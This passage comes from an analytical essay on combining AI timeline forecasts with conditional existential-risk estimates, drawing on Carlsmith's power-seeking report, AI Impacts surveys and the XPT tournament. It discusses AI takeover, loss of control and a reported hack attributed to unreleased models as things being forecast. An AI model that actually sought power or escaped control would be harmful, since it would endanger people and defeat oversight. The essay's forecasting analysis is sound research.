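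The six probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* can be multiplied because each premise assumes all the earlier ones and all six share the 2070 deadline. But the product covers only catastrophes in which APS systems seek power in ways that nobody intended. Carlsmith says there are other reasons to worry about existential catastrophe from AI, and deliberately leaves them out. The product excludes, for example, a catastrophe caused by a system without strategic awareness, or one in which people used APS systems to destroy their enemies and everyone else. The original 5% is therefore not an estimate of all existential risk from AI by 2070.

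### Different deadlines

AGI by 2043 and AGI by 2070 are different events even if "AGI" means the same thing in both. In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on one of two probabilities (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The first was the probability that somebody develops AGI by January 1, 2043. The second was the probability of an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system, given that somebody develops AGI by 2070. Schukraft and Favaloro defined AGI loosely as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less.

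Both questions are reasonable, and the contest didn't ask anyone to multiply the answers. Multiplying them would be another crossing error because they use different dates. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2070, with a 10% risk conditional on AGI by 2070. The risk from AGI that arrives by 2070 is 60% × 10%, or 6%. Using the 2043 probability instead gives 2%, which is the risk from AGI that arrives by 2043 only if that AGI is exactly as dangerous, on average, as AGI that arrives by 2070.

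The contest's second question also has no end date for the catastrophe. Good Judgment set one when it asked superforecasters about extinction, or a drastic loss of humanity's potential, by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. This still leaves 130 years between the two deadlines. Suppose a forecaster believes the following, and thinks that AI cannot cause a catastrophe without AGI:

- AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2070. If it does, there is a 4% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a further 6% chance between then and 2200.
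- AGI has a 30% chance of arriving between 2070 and 2200. If it does, there is an 8% chance of catastrophe by 2200.

The risk by 2070 is 50% × 4%, or 2%. The risk by 2200 is 50% × 10% plus 30% × 8%, or 7.4%. Multiplying the answers to the questions about AGI by 2070 and catastrophe by 2200 gives 50% × 10%, or 5%, which is neither the risk by 2070 nor the risk by 2200. The 5% includes catastrophes after 2070 but leaves out those caused by AGI that arrives after 2070.

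Even when a timeline probability and a conditional risk have the same deadline, the conditional risk can depend on when people expect the event. AGI that arrives in 2040 has sixty years to cause a catastrophe before 2100, while AGI that arrives in 2095 has five. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.2% in each year after arrival, the risk by 2100 would be about 11% for AGI in 2040 and 1% for AGI in 2095. Two people who are certain of AGI by 2100 and agree about how dangerous it is in any given year could therefore report conditional risks that differ by a factor of eleven. Someone who saw only those answers would mistake their disagreement about timing for one about how dangerous AI is.

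The risk from AGI may also depend on the year it arrives. If it arrives early, people have less time to learn how to control it. But Carlsmith notes that timelines affect how much we can learn about future risks from present-day systems, and researchers who study today's models will probably learn more about AGI if it arrives soon and resembles them.

A published arrival date can also depend on an unstated condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2026 survey said that most experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median forecast that it would occur by 2050. But the panel gave its dates on the assumption that AGI does arrive before 2100. A forecaster whose answers matched the expert medians would give AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the two gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same forecaster would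 give it a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065, reaching even odds between 2050 and 2065.

### Feasible, deployed and on sale

Carlsmith's first premise covers only whether APS systems are feasible, while the fourth is about deployed APS systems. Multiplying the chance that a system is feasible by the risk from a deployed one leaves out the chance that a feasible system is deployed. If a system has a 60% chance of being feasible, a 50% chance of being deployed if feasible, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if deployed, the risk is 3%. Leaving out the chance of deployment doubles the estimate to 6%.

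The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 definition of AGI also requires the system to be commercially available. On a strict reading, if a company built AGI and kept it for internal use, the institute's panel would have to say that AGI did not exist. This could soon matter in practice. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

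AI models can do harm even if they are not for sale. Mills attributes the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A catastrophe caused by an AGI that a company kept internal would count as risk outside the AGI event under the panel's definition, but not under a definition that required only that someone build the system. If companies seem more likely to hold back their best models, a forecaster should also lower the probability of AGI in the panel's sense, without expecting AI to be any less capable. To other people, the lower probability would look like doubt about how soon capable AI will arrive.

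### Group medians

Even when definitions and deadlines match, multiplying a group's median timeline probability by its median conditional risk may not give its median overall risk. In this example, all three forecasters have the same event in mind and think there is no risk unless it happens.

| | Timeline probability | Conditional risk | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Ben | 50% | 40% | 20% |
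| Cleo | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 0.8% |

Multiplying each person's timeline probability by their conditional risk gives that person's overall risk, but multiplying the two medians gives 5%, more than six times the median risk, because a different person has the median value in each column. Dividing the median risk by the median timeline probability also fails, giving a conditional risk of 1.6% when the median is 10%. Multiplying the medians can also understate the median risk. If the three forecasters had timeline probabilities of 90%, 20% and 10%, with conditional risks of 10%, 50% and 1%, the medians would multiply to 2% although the median risk was 9%.

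Averages work somewhat better. The average risk in the table is 7.1% and the average timeline probability is 45%, which together imply a conditional risk of about 16%. These figures are consistent with each other, although the average of the three conditional risks is 17% and Ben's high estimate accounts for most of the total. But averaging doesn't fix inconsistent answers. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* gives an example in which one of three judges assigns 0% to one claim but 60% to that claim and another both being true, which makes the group's average inconsistent too.

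Multiplying each person's own answers before taking the median is safer, but this requires individual forecasts, and many studies publish only group figures. The 40% chance of AGI by 2050 derived from the 2026 survey has the same weakness, because it combines the expert panel's median probability with its median year. The median of the experts' own probabilities for 2050 could be higher or lower.

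## How much of a gap between two forecasts can be put down to timelines?

Hugo's risk estimate of 12% is thirty times Lena's 0.4%. If the defining event is that machines can do every job by 2100, Hugo's timeline probability is twice Lena's (80% against 40%) and his conditional risk is fifteen times hers (15% against 1%). The two factors multiply to thirty. The timeline share is the part of the thirtyfold gap that comes from the factor of two, measured with logarithms:

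timeline share = ln(ratio of timeline probabilities) ÷ ln(ratio of total risks)

Here, timelines account for ln 2 ÷ ln 30 of the gap, or 0.69 ÷ 3.40, which is about 20%. If AI can cause a catastrophe only when the event happens, the remaining 80% comes from the conditional risks. The same calculation gives very different answers across Lena and Hugo's three events.

| Event by 2100 | Ratio of timeline probabilities | Ratio of conditional risks | Timeline share |
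|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office work | 1.06 | 28.4 | 2% |
| Machines can do every job | 2 | 15 | 20% |
| Machines have replaced nearly all workers | 15 | 2 | 80% |

Lena's and Hugo's beliefs don't change from row to row. Yet doubt about timelines explains either hardly any of Lena's optimism or most of it, depending on which event the timelines refer to.

### Why use logarithms?

The obvious alternative is to ask how many of the 11.6 percentage points between Lena's estimate and Hugo's higher one come from timelines. This has no clear answer, because a risk estimate is a product, and the effect of changing one factor depends on the size of the other. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) gives an example of a similar question that does have a clear answer: whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can work out each force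 from its own law and compare the two.

The share of the gap between Lena's and Hugo's forecasts that is due to timelines depends on which of his numbers for "machines can do every job" she adopts first. If she starts with his timeline probability, her estimate rises from 0.4% to 0.8%, and adopting his conditional risk then raises it to 12%. Timelines account for 0.4 of the 11.6 points, or 3%. If she starts with his conditional risk, her estimate rises from 0.4% to 6%, and adopting his timeline probability then raises it to 12%. Timelines then account for 6 points, or 52%. On a logarithmic scale the order makes no difference, because adopting Hugo's timeline probability doubles the estimate in both cases.

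Some economists and demographers deal with the problem by averaging over the possible orders. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, based a general method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain that this method is the only one with four properties: the contributions add up to the total, the order doesn't affect them, a factor that never changes the outcome gets zero, and the contributions are linear in the outcome. Two factors have two possible orders, so the contribution of timelines is the average of 0.4 and 6 points, which is 3.2 points or 28%.

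The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa had published an equivalent method for two factors in 1955. She wanted to separate how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from one population being older and how much came from people of the same age dying at different rates. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) explain in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, she calculated the part due to age by multiplying the difference in each age group's share of the population by the average of that group's two death rates, then adding up the results. For Lena and Hugo, the futures in which the event happens are one "age group" and those in which it doesn't are the other. The second group has no risk, so the timeline part is (80% − 40%) × (15% + 1%)/2, which is again 3.2 points.

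Averaging in percentage points attributes 3%, 28% and 72% of the gap to timelines for the three events, compared with 2%, 20% and 80% on the logarithmic scale. The share depends much more on the event here than on the scale.

Logarithms suit this debate because people usually compare very small risks as ratios. Rises from 0.4% to 0.8% and from 6% to 12% are both doublings, although the second is fifteen times as large in points. Energy analysts also split changes in emissions among factors such as population and energy use, and *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (Ang, 2005) recommends a logarithmic method for doing so. For Lena and Hugo, this method multiplies the 11.6-point gap by the timeline share, so timelines contribute about 2.4 points if the event is that machines can do every job.

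The logarithmic share is undefined if anyone gives a probability of zero, and it becomes very unstable when two risk estimates are close together. If two people put the risk at 5% and 5.5%, and the one with the higher estimate gives the event twice the probability that the other does, the timeline share is over 700%. The formula is really only useful for large gaps.

It also assumes that there is no risk outside the event. Omar has the same 0.4% total risk as Lena and the same 4% timeline probability for machines replacing nearly all workers, but half of his risk lies outside that event. Hugo's timeline probability is 15 times Omar's and his conditional risk is 4 times Omar's. Multiplying these gives a ratio of 60, but Hugo's total risk is only 30 times Omar's. The shares then come to 80% for timelines and 41% for conditional risk, which add up to more than 100% of the gap.

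Kitagawa's method still works for Omar because it allows for some risk in both groups of futures. It attributes 6.9 of the 11.6 points, or 60%, to timelines. Another option is to average over the orders on a logarithmic scale, as *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) does for the growth of economic output. Timelines then account for 60% of the gap if Omar adopts Hugo's timeline probability first and 80% if he adopts it last, for an average of 70%.

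### Why the share depends on the event

Take any event E without which neither Lena nor Hugo thinks AI can cause the catastrophe C. With subscripts for the two forecasters, the timeline share is

ln(P_Hugo(E) / P_Lena(E)) ÷ ln(P_Hugo(C) / P_Lena(C))

E doesn't appear in the second logarithm, which stays at ln 30 whichever event one chooses. The first logarithm depends entirely on E:

- If both are certain that E will happen, the ratio of their timeline probabilities is 1. Since ln 1 is zero, the timeline share is 0%.
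- If E is the catastrophe itself, the two logarithms are the same and the timeline share is 100%. Both conditional risks are also 100%, because a catastrophe is certain given that it happens.
- If Lena thinks E more likely than Hugo does, the ratio is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and so is the timeline share.

A contrived enough choice of event can also produce any timeline share between 0% and 100%. Let E be "AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, or a ten-sided die rolled in 2100 shows a one", and suppose both forecasters think the die is unrelated to AI. Lena gives E a probability of 10% plus 90% of 0.4%, or 10.4%. Hugo gives it 10% plus 90% of 12%, or 20.8%. The timeline share is 20%, almost exactly the same as for machines that can do every job. Replacing the die with a lottery with different odds would give any other share in the range.

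Nobody would use that event in a survey, but it proves that the share of a gap put down to timelines depends on the event chosen as well as on the two people's beliefs.

The three events in the table are more sensible. To show why their shares differ, the next table breaks the gap into steps, each of which assumes the one before it.

| Step | Lena | Hugo | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
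| AI can do most office work | 90% | 95% | 1.06 | 2% |
| Machines can then do every job | 44% | 84% | 1.9 | 19% |
| They then replace nearly all workers | 10% | 75% | 7.5 | 59% |
| AI then causes a catastrophe | 10% | 20% | 2 | 20% |

Lena and Hugo disagree most about whether machines that can do every job will replace the people who do those jobs. If transformative AI is defined as machines that can do every job, this disagreement counts towards conditional risk, and timelines account for 20% of the gap between their forecasts. Defining it as the replacement itself makes the disagreement part of timelines and raises their share to 80%.

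The timeline share is negative when the optimist thinks the event is more likely than the pessimist does. Suppose the event is AI running most hospitals and power grids without human supervision by 2100, and both forecasters think a catastrophe would require this. Lena trusts AI and expects other people to trust it too, so she gives the event 50%. Hugo expects a series of accidents to put people off, so he gives it 25%. Lena's conditional risk is 0.8% and Hugo's is 48%, a sixtyfold difference. The timeline share is −20%, and conditional risk accounts for 120% of the gap.

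Negative contributions are common in energy research. In *A Logarithmic Mean Divisia Index Decomposition of CO2 Emissions from Energy Use* (2024), a study of Romania, a negative contribution means that a factor reduced emissions. Here it means that the difference in timelines makes the gap between the two forecasts smaller than it would otherwise be. "Share" is a poor word for such a contribution, and Audoly and colleagues warn that treating contributions as proportions can mislead when some are negative.

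### What would Lena believe on Hugo's timelines?

The same question can be put without logarithms. Give Lena Hugo's timeline probability, leave her conditional risk alone, and see what happens to her estimate:

- For AI that can do most office work, it rises from 0.4% to 0.42%.
- For machines that can do every job, it rises to 0.8%.
- For machines that have replaced nearly all workers, it rises to 6%.

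This substitution test contains the same information as the timeline share but is easier to picture. If Lena accepted Hugo's timelines, she would become fairly worried under the last definition, but her level of worry would barely change under the office-work definition. In reverse, if Hugo accepted Lena's timelines, his 12% would fall to 11.4%, 6% or 0.8%, depending on the definition.

"Lena on Hugo's timelines" can have three different risk estimates, depending on how much of Hugo's picture she adopts. If she accepts his 80% chance of machines that can do every job, but keeps her own view that such machines have only a one in ten chance of replacing nearly everyone, the chance of replacement is 8%, far below Hugo's 60%. Her risk estimate is then 0.8%. If she also accepted his view of what happens next, the chance of replacement would rise to 60% and her risk estimate to 6%, which is also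 correct but answers a different question.

Lena might not keep her conditional risk fixed in practice. She might give catastrophe a 10% chance after mass replacement because she thinks only a reckless society would let machines replace nearly everyone. If she came to expect replacement because many countries were introducing it carefully, she would have reason to lower the 10%, but she might raise it if the reason was a reckless arms race.

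Frank (2026) points out in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that, in general, splitting the difference between two products is only algebra. The split becomes a claim about causes when somebody decides what to hold fixed in an imagined comparison, and people who care about different questions will hold different things fixed. The 6% is therefore a prediction about Lena only if her reasons for changing her timelines don't affect how dangerous she thinks AI would be.

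### Are some events better places to cut?

One reply is that these examples exaggerate the problem. Nobody cares about the die, and office work has little to do with human extinction. Perhaps there is a natural place to divide whether dangerous AI will arrive from whether people will cope with it.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) objects to defining transformative AI by economic growth. He argues that timelines should focus on the danger itself, and specifically on the "point of no return", when "we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk". Advances in AI would lead to both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run might be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, yet still be able to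 guide a political faction to power. Kokotajlo also points out that European colonial powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, while growth in world output only really picked up around 1850.

This is a good argument against using growth as a warning sign. Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up, and that it would probably be a gradual loss of influence. The definition is imprecise, but Kokotajlo prefers it to a precise one that misses what matters.

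The point of no return is a poor event for measuring timeline scepticism, though, because it is close to the catastrophe. Suppose Lena gives the point of no return a 0.5% chance by 2100 and Hugo gives it 13%, and both think a catastrophe could only come after it. The timeline share is 96%. But Lena may expect very capable AI as soon as Hugo does, and give the point of no return a low probability only because she thinks developers will keep control of the AI. Her confidence in safety would then look like doubt about timelines.

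A better candidate is the first point at which AI could cause the catastrophe if nobody stopped it. No AI catastrophe can happen before then, so the risk without the event is zero by definition and the formula is exact. Adoption by companies matters only if the danger depends on it. The event also matches what people usually mean when they ask whether somebody doubts that the danger will arise or thinks we will overcome it. Carlsmith chose the properties of APS systems for a similar reason.

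Even so, this choice makes some large assumptions, including that forecasters agree about how capable AI has to be before it is dangerous. Suppose Nora and Paul both give an 80% chance that machines able to do every job will exist by 2100, and a 10% chance that far more capable machines will. Nora thinks machines that can do every job could overpower humanity, and puts the total risk at 12%. Paul thinks only the far more capable machines could, and puts it at 0.4%. For "AI that could cause a catastrophe", Nora's timeline probability is therefore 80% and Paul's is 10%, which makes the timeline share of the gap 61% even though they agree completely about the pace of progress.

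What an AI system "could" do also depends on the world's defences. A system that could help someone start a devastating pandemic in 2026 might be unable to do so in a world with much better vaccines and disease monitoring. Forecasters who assume different defences will give different dates for the same system. There may also be several thresholds, because a system that helps a terrorist design a pathogen needn't be able to take over a country. Kokotajlo likewise allows that fairly weak AI could cause a point of no return in the wrong hands. If the earliest route to disaster sets the date, many forecasters may give the event a probability close to 100%, and its timeline share will be close to zero.

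The best event therefore depends on why someone wants the split. An event that progress can visibly bring about, such as machines that can do every job, is a sensible choice for finding out whether rapid progress should worry an optimist. An event closer to the catastrophe is more useful for finding out how long society has to prepare, but that closeness alone will tend to raise the timeline share.

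*Why They Disagree* counts disagreements, so it doesn't have to choose an event. Its researchers used several language models to compare the podcast's optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and find the root disagreements, those that would remain even if another were settled. On average across nearly 7,500 pairs of conflicting arguments, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and only about 4% were about definitions.

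The 26% includes forecasts about more than arrival dates, so it is not a timeline share. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Counting also gives every root disagreement in an argument equal weight, but Lena and Hugo's disagreement about replacing workers accounts for far more of their gap than their disagreement about office work. The low figure for definitions suggests that people rarely argue about what the terms mean, but a definition can change a timeline share from 20% to 80% without anyone arguing about it.

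### One definition or two

The share of the gap put down to timelines can legitimately depend on the definition of transformative AI, as long as the definition is stated. "Timelines account for 20% of the gap" is incomplete without it. Between Lena and Hugo, timelines account for 20% of the gap if transformative AI means machines that can do every job by 2100, and 80% if it means the replacement of workers by then. Giving both figures makes it clear that much of their disagreement is about the step from the first event to the second.

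Using a different definition for each forecaster gives the wrong timeline share. Suppose one article reports that Lena gives "AGI" a 4% chance, meaning the replacement of nearly all workers, and another reports that Hugo gives "AGI" 95%, meaning AI that can do most office work. The timeline share comes out at 93%, higher than the share for any of the three events. Taking Lena's 90% for office work and Hugo's 60% for replacement gives −12%, as if Lena expected more from AI than Hugo.

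This mistake is harder to notice than multiplying one event's timeline probability by another event's conditional risk, which gives a total that the forecaster would reject. Here each person's numbers are consistent. Lena's 4% timeline probability times her 10% conditional risk is 0.4%, and Hugo's 95% times his 12.6% is 12%. The ratios between their timeline probabilities and between their conditional risks multiply to thirty, which is also the ratio between their totals. The arithmetic is correct, so the only way to catch the error is to read the two questions that Lena and Hugo answered.

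## Do surveys of AI researchers ask about the same AI in their timeline and risk questions?

The timeline and risk questions in these surveys are mostly not about the same AI. AI Impacts has asked thousands of AI researchers when HLMI and full automation of labour will arrive, and how likely AI is to end in disaster. Of the four disaster questions in its 2023 survey, one concerned HLMI and the other three named no particular kind of AI.

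For that survey, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. It offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that the invitation wouldn't mainly attract people worried about risk. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and a response rate of 17%. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives 352 respondents and a response rate of 21% for the 2016 survey.

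There was also a survey in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that its results were "coming soon". The 2023 answers were still the standard reference when Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used them as the human benchmark for the answers of 241 language models.

Nobody answered every question. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly chose who would date HLMI (1,714 usable answers) and who would date full automation (774).

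### Two dates, decades apart

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

These dates come from averages, though people often call them medians. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average probability of HLMI reaches 50%. The median respondent can give a different date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the median answer in 2016 for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years, or 2116, which is 22 years earlier than the date from the averaged curve for the same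 survey.

Although HLMI seems to entail full automation, respondents in all three surveys predicted that full automation would come much later than HLMI. In 2023, they even predicted that two single occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated after HLMI arrived.

### Why the dates differ

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they suggest several possible causes.

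First, people may not see tasks and occupations as closely connected. "Task" might suggest something short and self-contained, while "surgeon" suggests years of training and responsibility for patients. From test interviews, the researchers also guessed that people pictured physical work only when asked about jobs, or mistook automation for adoption. The survey offers some evidence against the guess about physical work. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. No manual trade was in the top five categories, although healthcare, which came third, involves plenty of physical work.

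Question order may also explain why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI. They dated full automation right after dating a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they could hardly give an early date for all jobs. The HLMI question had no list of occupations before it. Because the list always came before the full-automation question, the surveys can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the word "occupation".

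The instructions also differed, since only those for the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain a 69-year gap only if respondents thought a disruption lasting decades was quite likely, and nothing else in the results suggests that they did.

AI Impacts also varied the format of its timing questions. Half the respondents gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10 and 20 years. In 2023, answers in the first format implied an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, while answers in the second implied 34 years. Format can't explain the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation, because AI Impacts used both formats for both milestones and combined the answers. But the HLMI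 results show that changing a question's format without changing its meaning can double the forecast time.

Alexander's simpler explanation is that most respondents made up an opinion on the spot. In a 2010 poll, more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than supported the same right for "homosexuals", though presumably everyone knew the words meant the same thing. Wording easily sways people without a settled view, and many AI researchers work on computer vision or robot arms, not on predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something similar would arrive. The size of the format effect makes this explanation fairly convincing, although it doesn't account for why asking about occupations in particular produces later dates.

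### Four questions about disaster

Nearly all respondents answered the question about HLMI, in which they had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Each respondent then got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These are the results for 2023.

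| Cause of the disaster | Assumes HLMI? | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes | None | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| "Future AI advances" | No | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | No | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" | No | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The medians are similar, but some of the answers are inconsistent. A disaster caused by losing control of advanced AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI advances, so the median in the third row should be no higher than the one in the second, but it is twice as high. One possible reason is that some respondents read "future advanced AI systems" as implying that such systems will certainly exist, and estimated the risk on that assumption.

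The first two rows are also hard to reconcile. Suppose someone whose answers matched the two means gave HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing. HLMI would then contribute 80% × 9%, or 7.2 points, to the total risk of 16.2%. The other 9 points would have to come from the 20% of futures without HLMI, so the risk in those futures would be 45%. Hardly anyone can believe that AI would be five times as dangerous if it never became able to do every task.

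The question format may partly explain the difference, since people probably give the worst outcome a lower probability when they divide 100% among five outcomes than when they are asked about it alone. Some people might also think that permanent disempowerment would be bad but not "extremely bad". Chance is an unlikely explanation with groups this large.

### Which answers can be multiplied?

Only the HLMI question gives a conditional risk for a milestone that the survey also dated. The best figure to use is the mean of 9%, because the 50% for 2047 is also a mean:

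HLMI by 2047: 50% × 9% = 4.5%

The 4.5% is a rough estimate of the chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and eventually turns out extremely badly, so it excludes disasters from HLMI that arrives later. It assumes that early HLMI is as dangerous as late HLMI, that science isn't disrupted, and that people who expect HLMI soon don't give systematically higher or lower risks than others. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could avoid the last assumption by multiplying each person's own numbers.

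Here is the same calculation for the other milestone:

Full automation by 2116: 50% × 9% = 4.5%

This product isn't valid, because respondents gave the 9% assuming HLMI would exist, and no question asked them to assume full automation. If they saw the two as the same event, the 9% would apply to both, but then their 50% dates should also match, and these were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. If they saw full automation as a much more extreme change, they might well have given a higher risk for it. More than a quarter of all respondents gave dates for full automation and then a risk conditional on HLMI, so even their individual answers can't be multiplied.

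Answers to the other three risk questions don't need to be multiplied by a timeline probability. The 5% for "future AI advances" within 100 years already allows for the chance that dangerous AI doesn't arrive in that time. Multiplying it by a 50% chance of HLMI would count that possibility twice and wrongly halve the risk.

People who quote the survey don't always keep the condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) keeps it, reporting that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, "conditional on the development of AI that can outperform humans on all tasks". AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, gives the 5% for extremely bad outcomes without mentioning HLMI. The omission makes little difference to a reader who is sure that HLMI will arrive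 eventually, but it matters more to one who thinks it may never arrive or who combines the figure with a timeline from another source.

The abbreviation "HLMI" also has more than one meaning. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a group of forecasters' median date for HLMI as 2030, but uses the term for human-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That definition doesn't require physical skills such as wiring a house. Combining the 2030 date with the survey's 9% would therefore mix forecasts about two different events.

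### Did respondents have one event in mind?

The risk question with a deadline can be used as a rough test of which forecast date the risk answers fit. The mean risk is 14.4% within 100 years and 16.2% with no deadline, so the deadline removes only about a ninth of the risk. If AI became dangerous only with full automation, and full automation were certain to arrive one day, the deadline should remove nearly half the risk, because the 2023 forecast gives full automation only a little more than an even chance of arriving within 100 years.

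This fits HLMI much better, which has an even chance of arriving in the first 24 of the 100 years. Respondents may have been thinking of something like HLMI, or of weaker AI that could arrive even sooner. They may equally have paid little attention to the deadline. Two random groups that both answered "about 5%" without thinking hard about dates would produce the same pattern.

If the danger depends on full automation, its conditional risk should be about 28%, which is 14.4% divided by a probability of just over 50%. If the danger depends on HLMI, the conditional risk should be at least 14.4%, because HLMI can't be more than 100% likely. Both results assume that AI can't cause the disaster without the milestone. The 9% that respondents gave is well below both, so it is doubtful whether that figure belongs with either date.

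These surveys therefore provide little evidence about whether timeline scepticism keeps risk estimates low. Three of the four risk questions have no deadline, so expecting AI late is a reason to give a low answer only if the respondent thinks it may never arrive. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier, while the medians for the three risk questions asked in both years stayed at 5%, 5% and 10%. One would expect this if people thought the date had no effect on the danger, but also if they didn't connect the two subjects at all.

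### How well does the 5% hold up?

In discussing their own results, Grace and colleagues caution that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording have large effects, "even aggregate answers to any particular question are not an accurate guide". They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an informed guess. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

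Grace defends the headline figure more firmly in the *FAQ*. She argues that if the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to a disaster within 100 years, the median for all time must also be at least 5%. This is sound for the three extinction questions, because a disaster within 100 years is also a disaster at some time. The argument doesn't extend to the HLMI question, because a 5% risk given HLMI means a 5% risk overall only if HLMI is certain or AI is just as dangerous without it.

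She also rejects the idea that the result arose because worried researchers were more likely to respond. The median answer to the extinction questions was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. She disagrees that "5%" is just how people write a tiny number, because someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave answers well above 5%.

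These are good replies to the charge that AI researchers aren't concerned. AI Impacts also treats the similar answers to all four questions as a sign that the result is robust, which is less convincing. The questions differ in their deadlines, their assumptions and the causes they name, so someone with a definite picture of the future would usually give them different answers. A median of 5% on most of the questions is good evidence of widespread unease, but weak evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 2% or 15%. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a separate 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues that used the same wording for the HLMI question and found a median of 2% for "extremely bad".

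Grace concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent, and that it isn't clear which disasters they have in mind. Some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those outcomes than about extinction. She warns that summarizing the result as "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead readers.

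## What did the same tournament forecasters answer under different definitions?

In the AI Impacts surveys, different people answered different questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), many of the same people forecast the arrival of several versions of advanced AI. In a follow-up survey, they also estimated the risk of extinction assuming that two of those versions had arrived. Their answers show how much timeline forecasts change with the definition when the forecasters stay mostly the same.

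The tournament ran from June to October 2022. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading what other teams had written. For questions that would resolve by 2030, the organisers scored accuracy in the usual way. For later dates, they rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say, because no one could collect a prize after human extinction. They also paid for persuasive explanations.

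The survey ran after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. Respondents didn't work in teams and weren't rewarded for accuracy. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, so some respondents answered before it was available and others had probably tried it. The respondents were 78 superforecasters and 59 experts. Of the experts, 23 were AI specialists, called "domain experts" below.

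### Three events, three timeline shares

The table combines medians from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* with the extinction figures from Hadshar's companion post on AI risk. AGI has the survey's definition, which is cheap substitutes for human labour or an equally profound change. Transformative AI means a year of growth above 15%.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio | Timeline share |
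|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.9% | 87% | 1.2 | 7% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% | 3.9 | 63% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 | |
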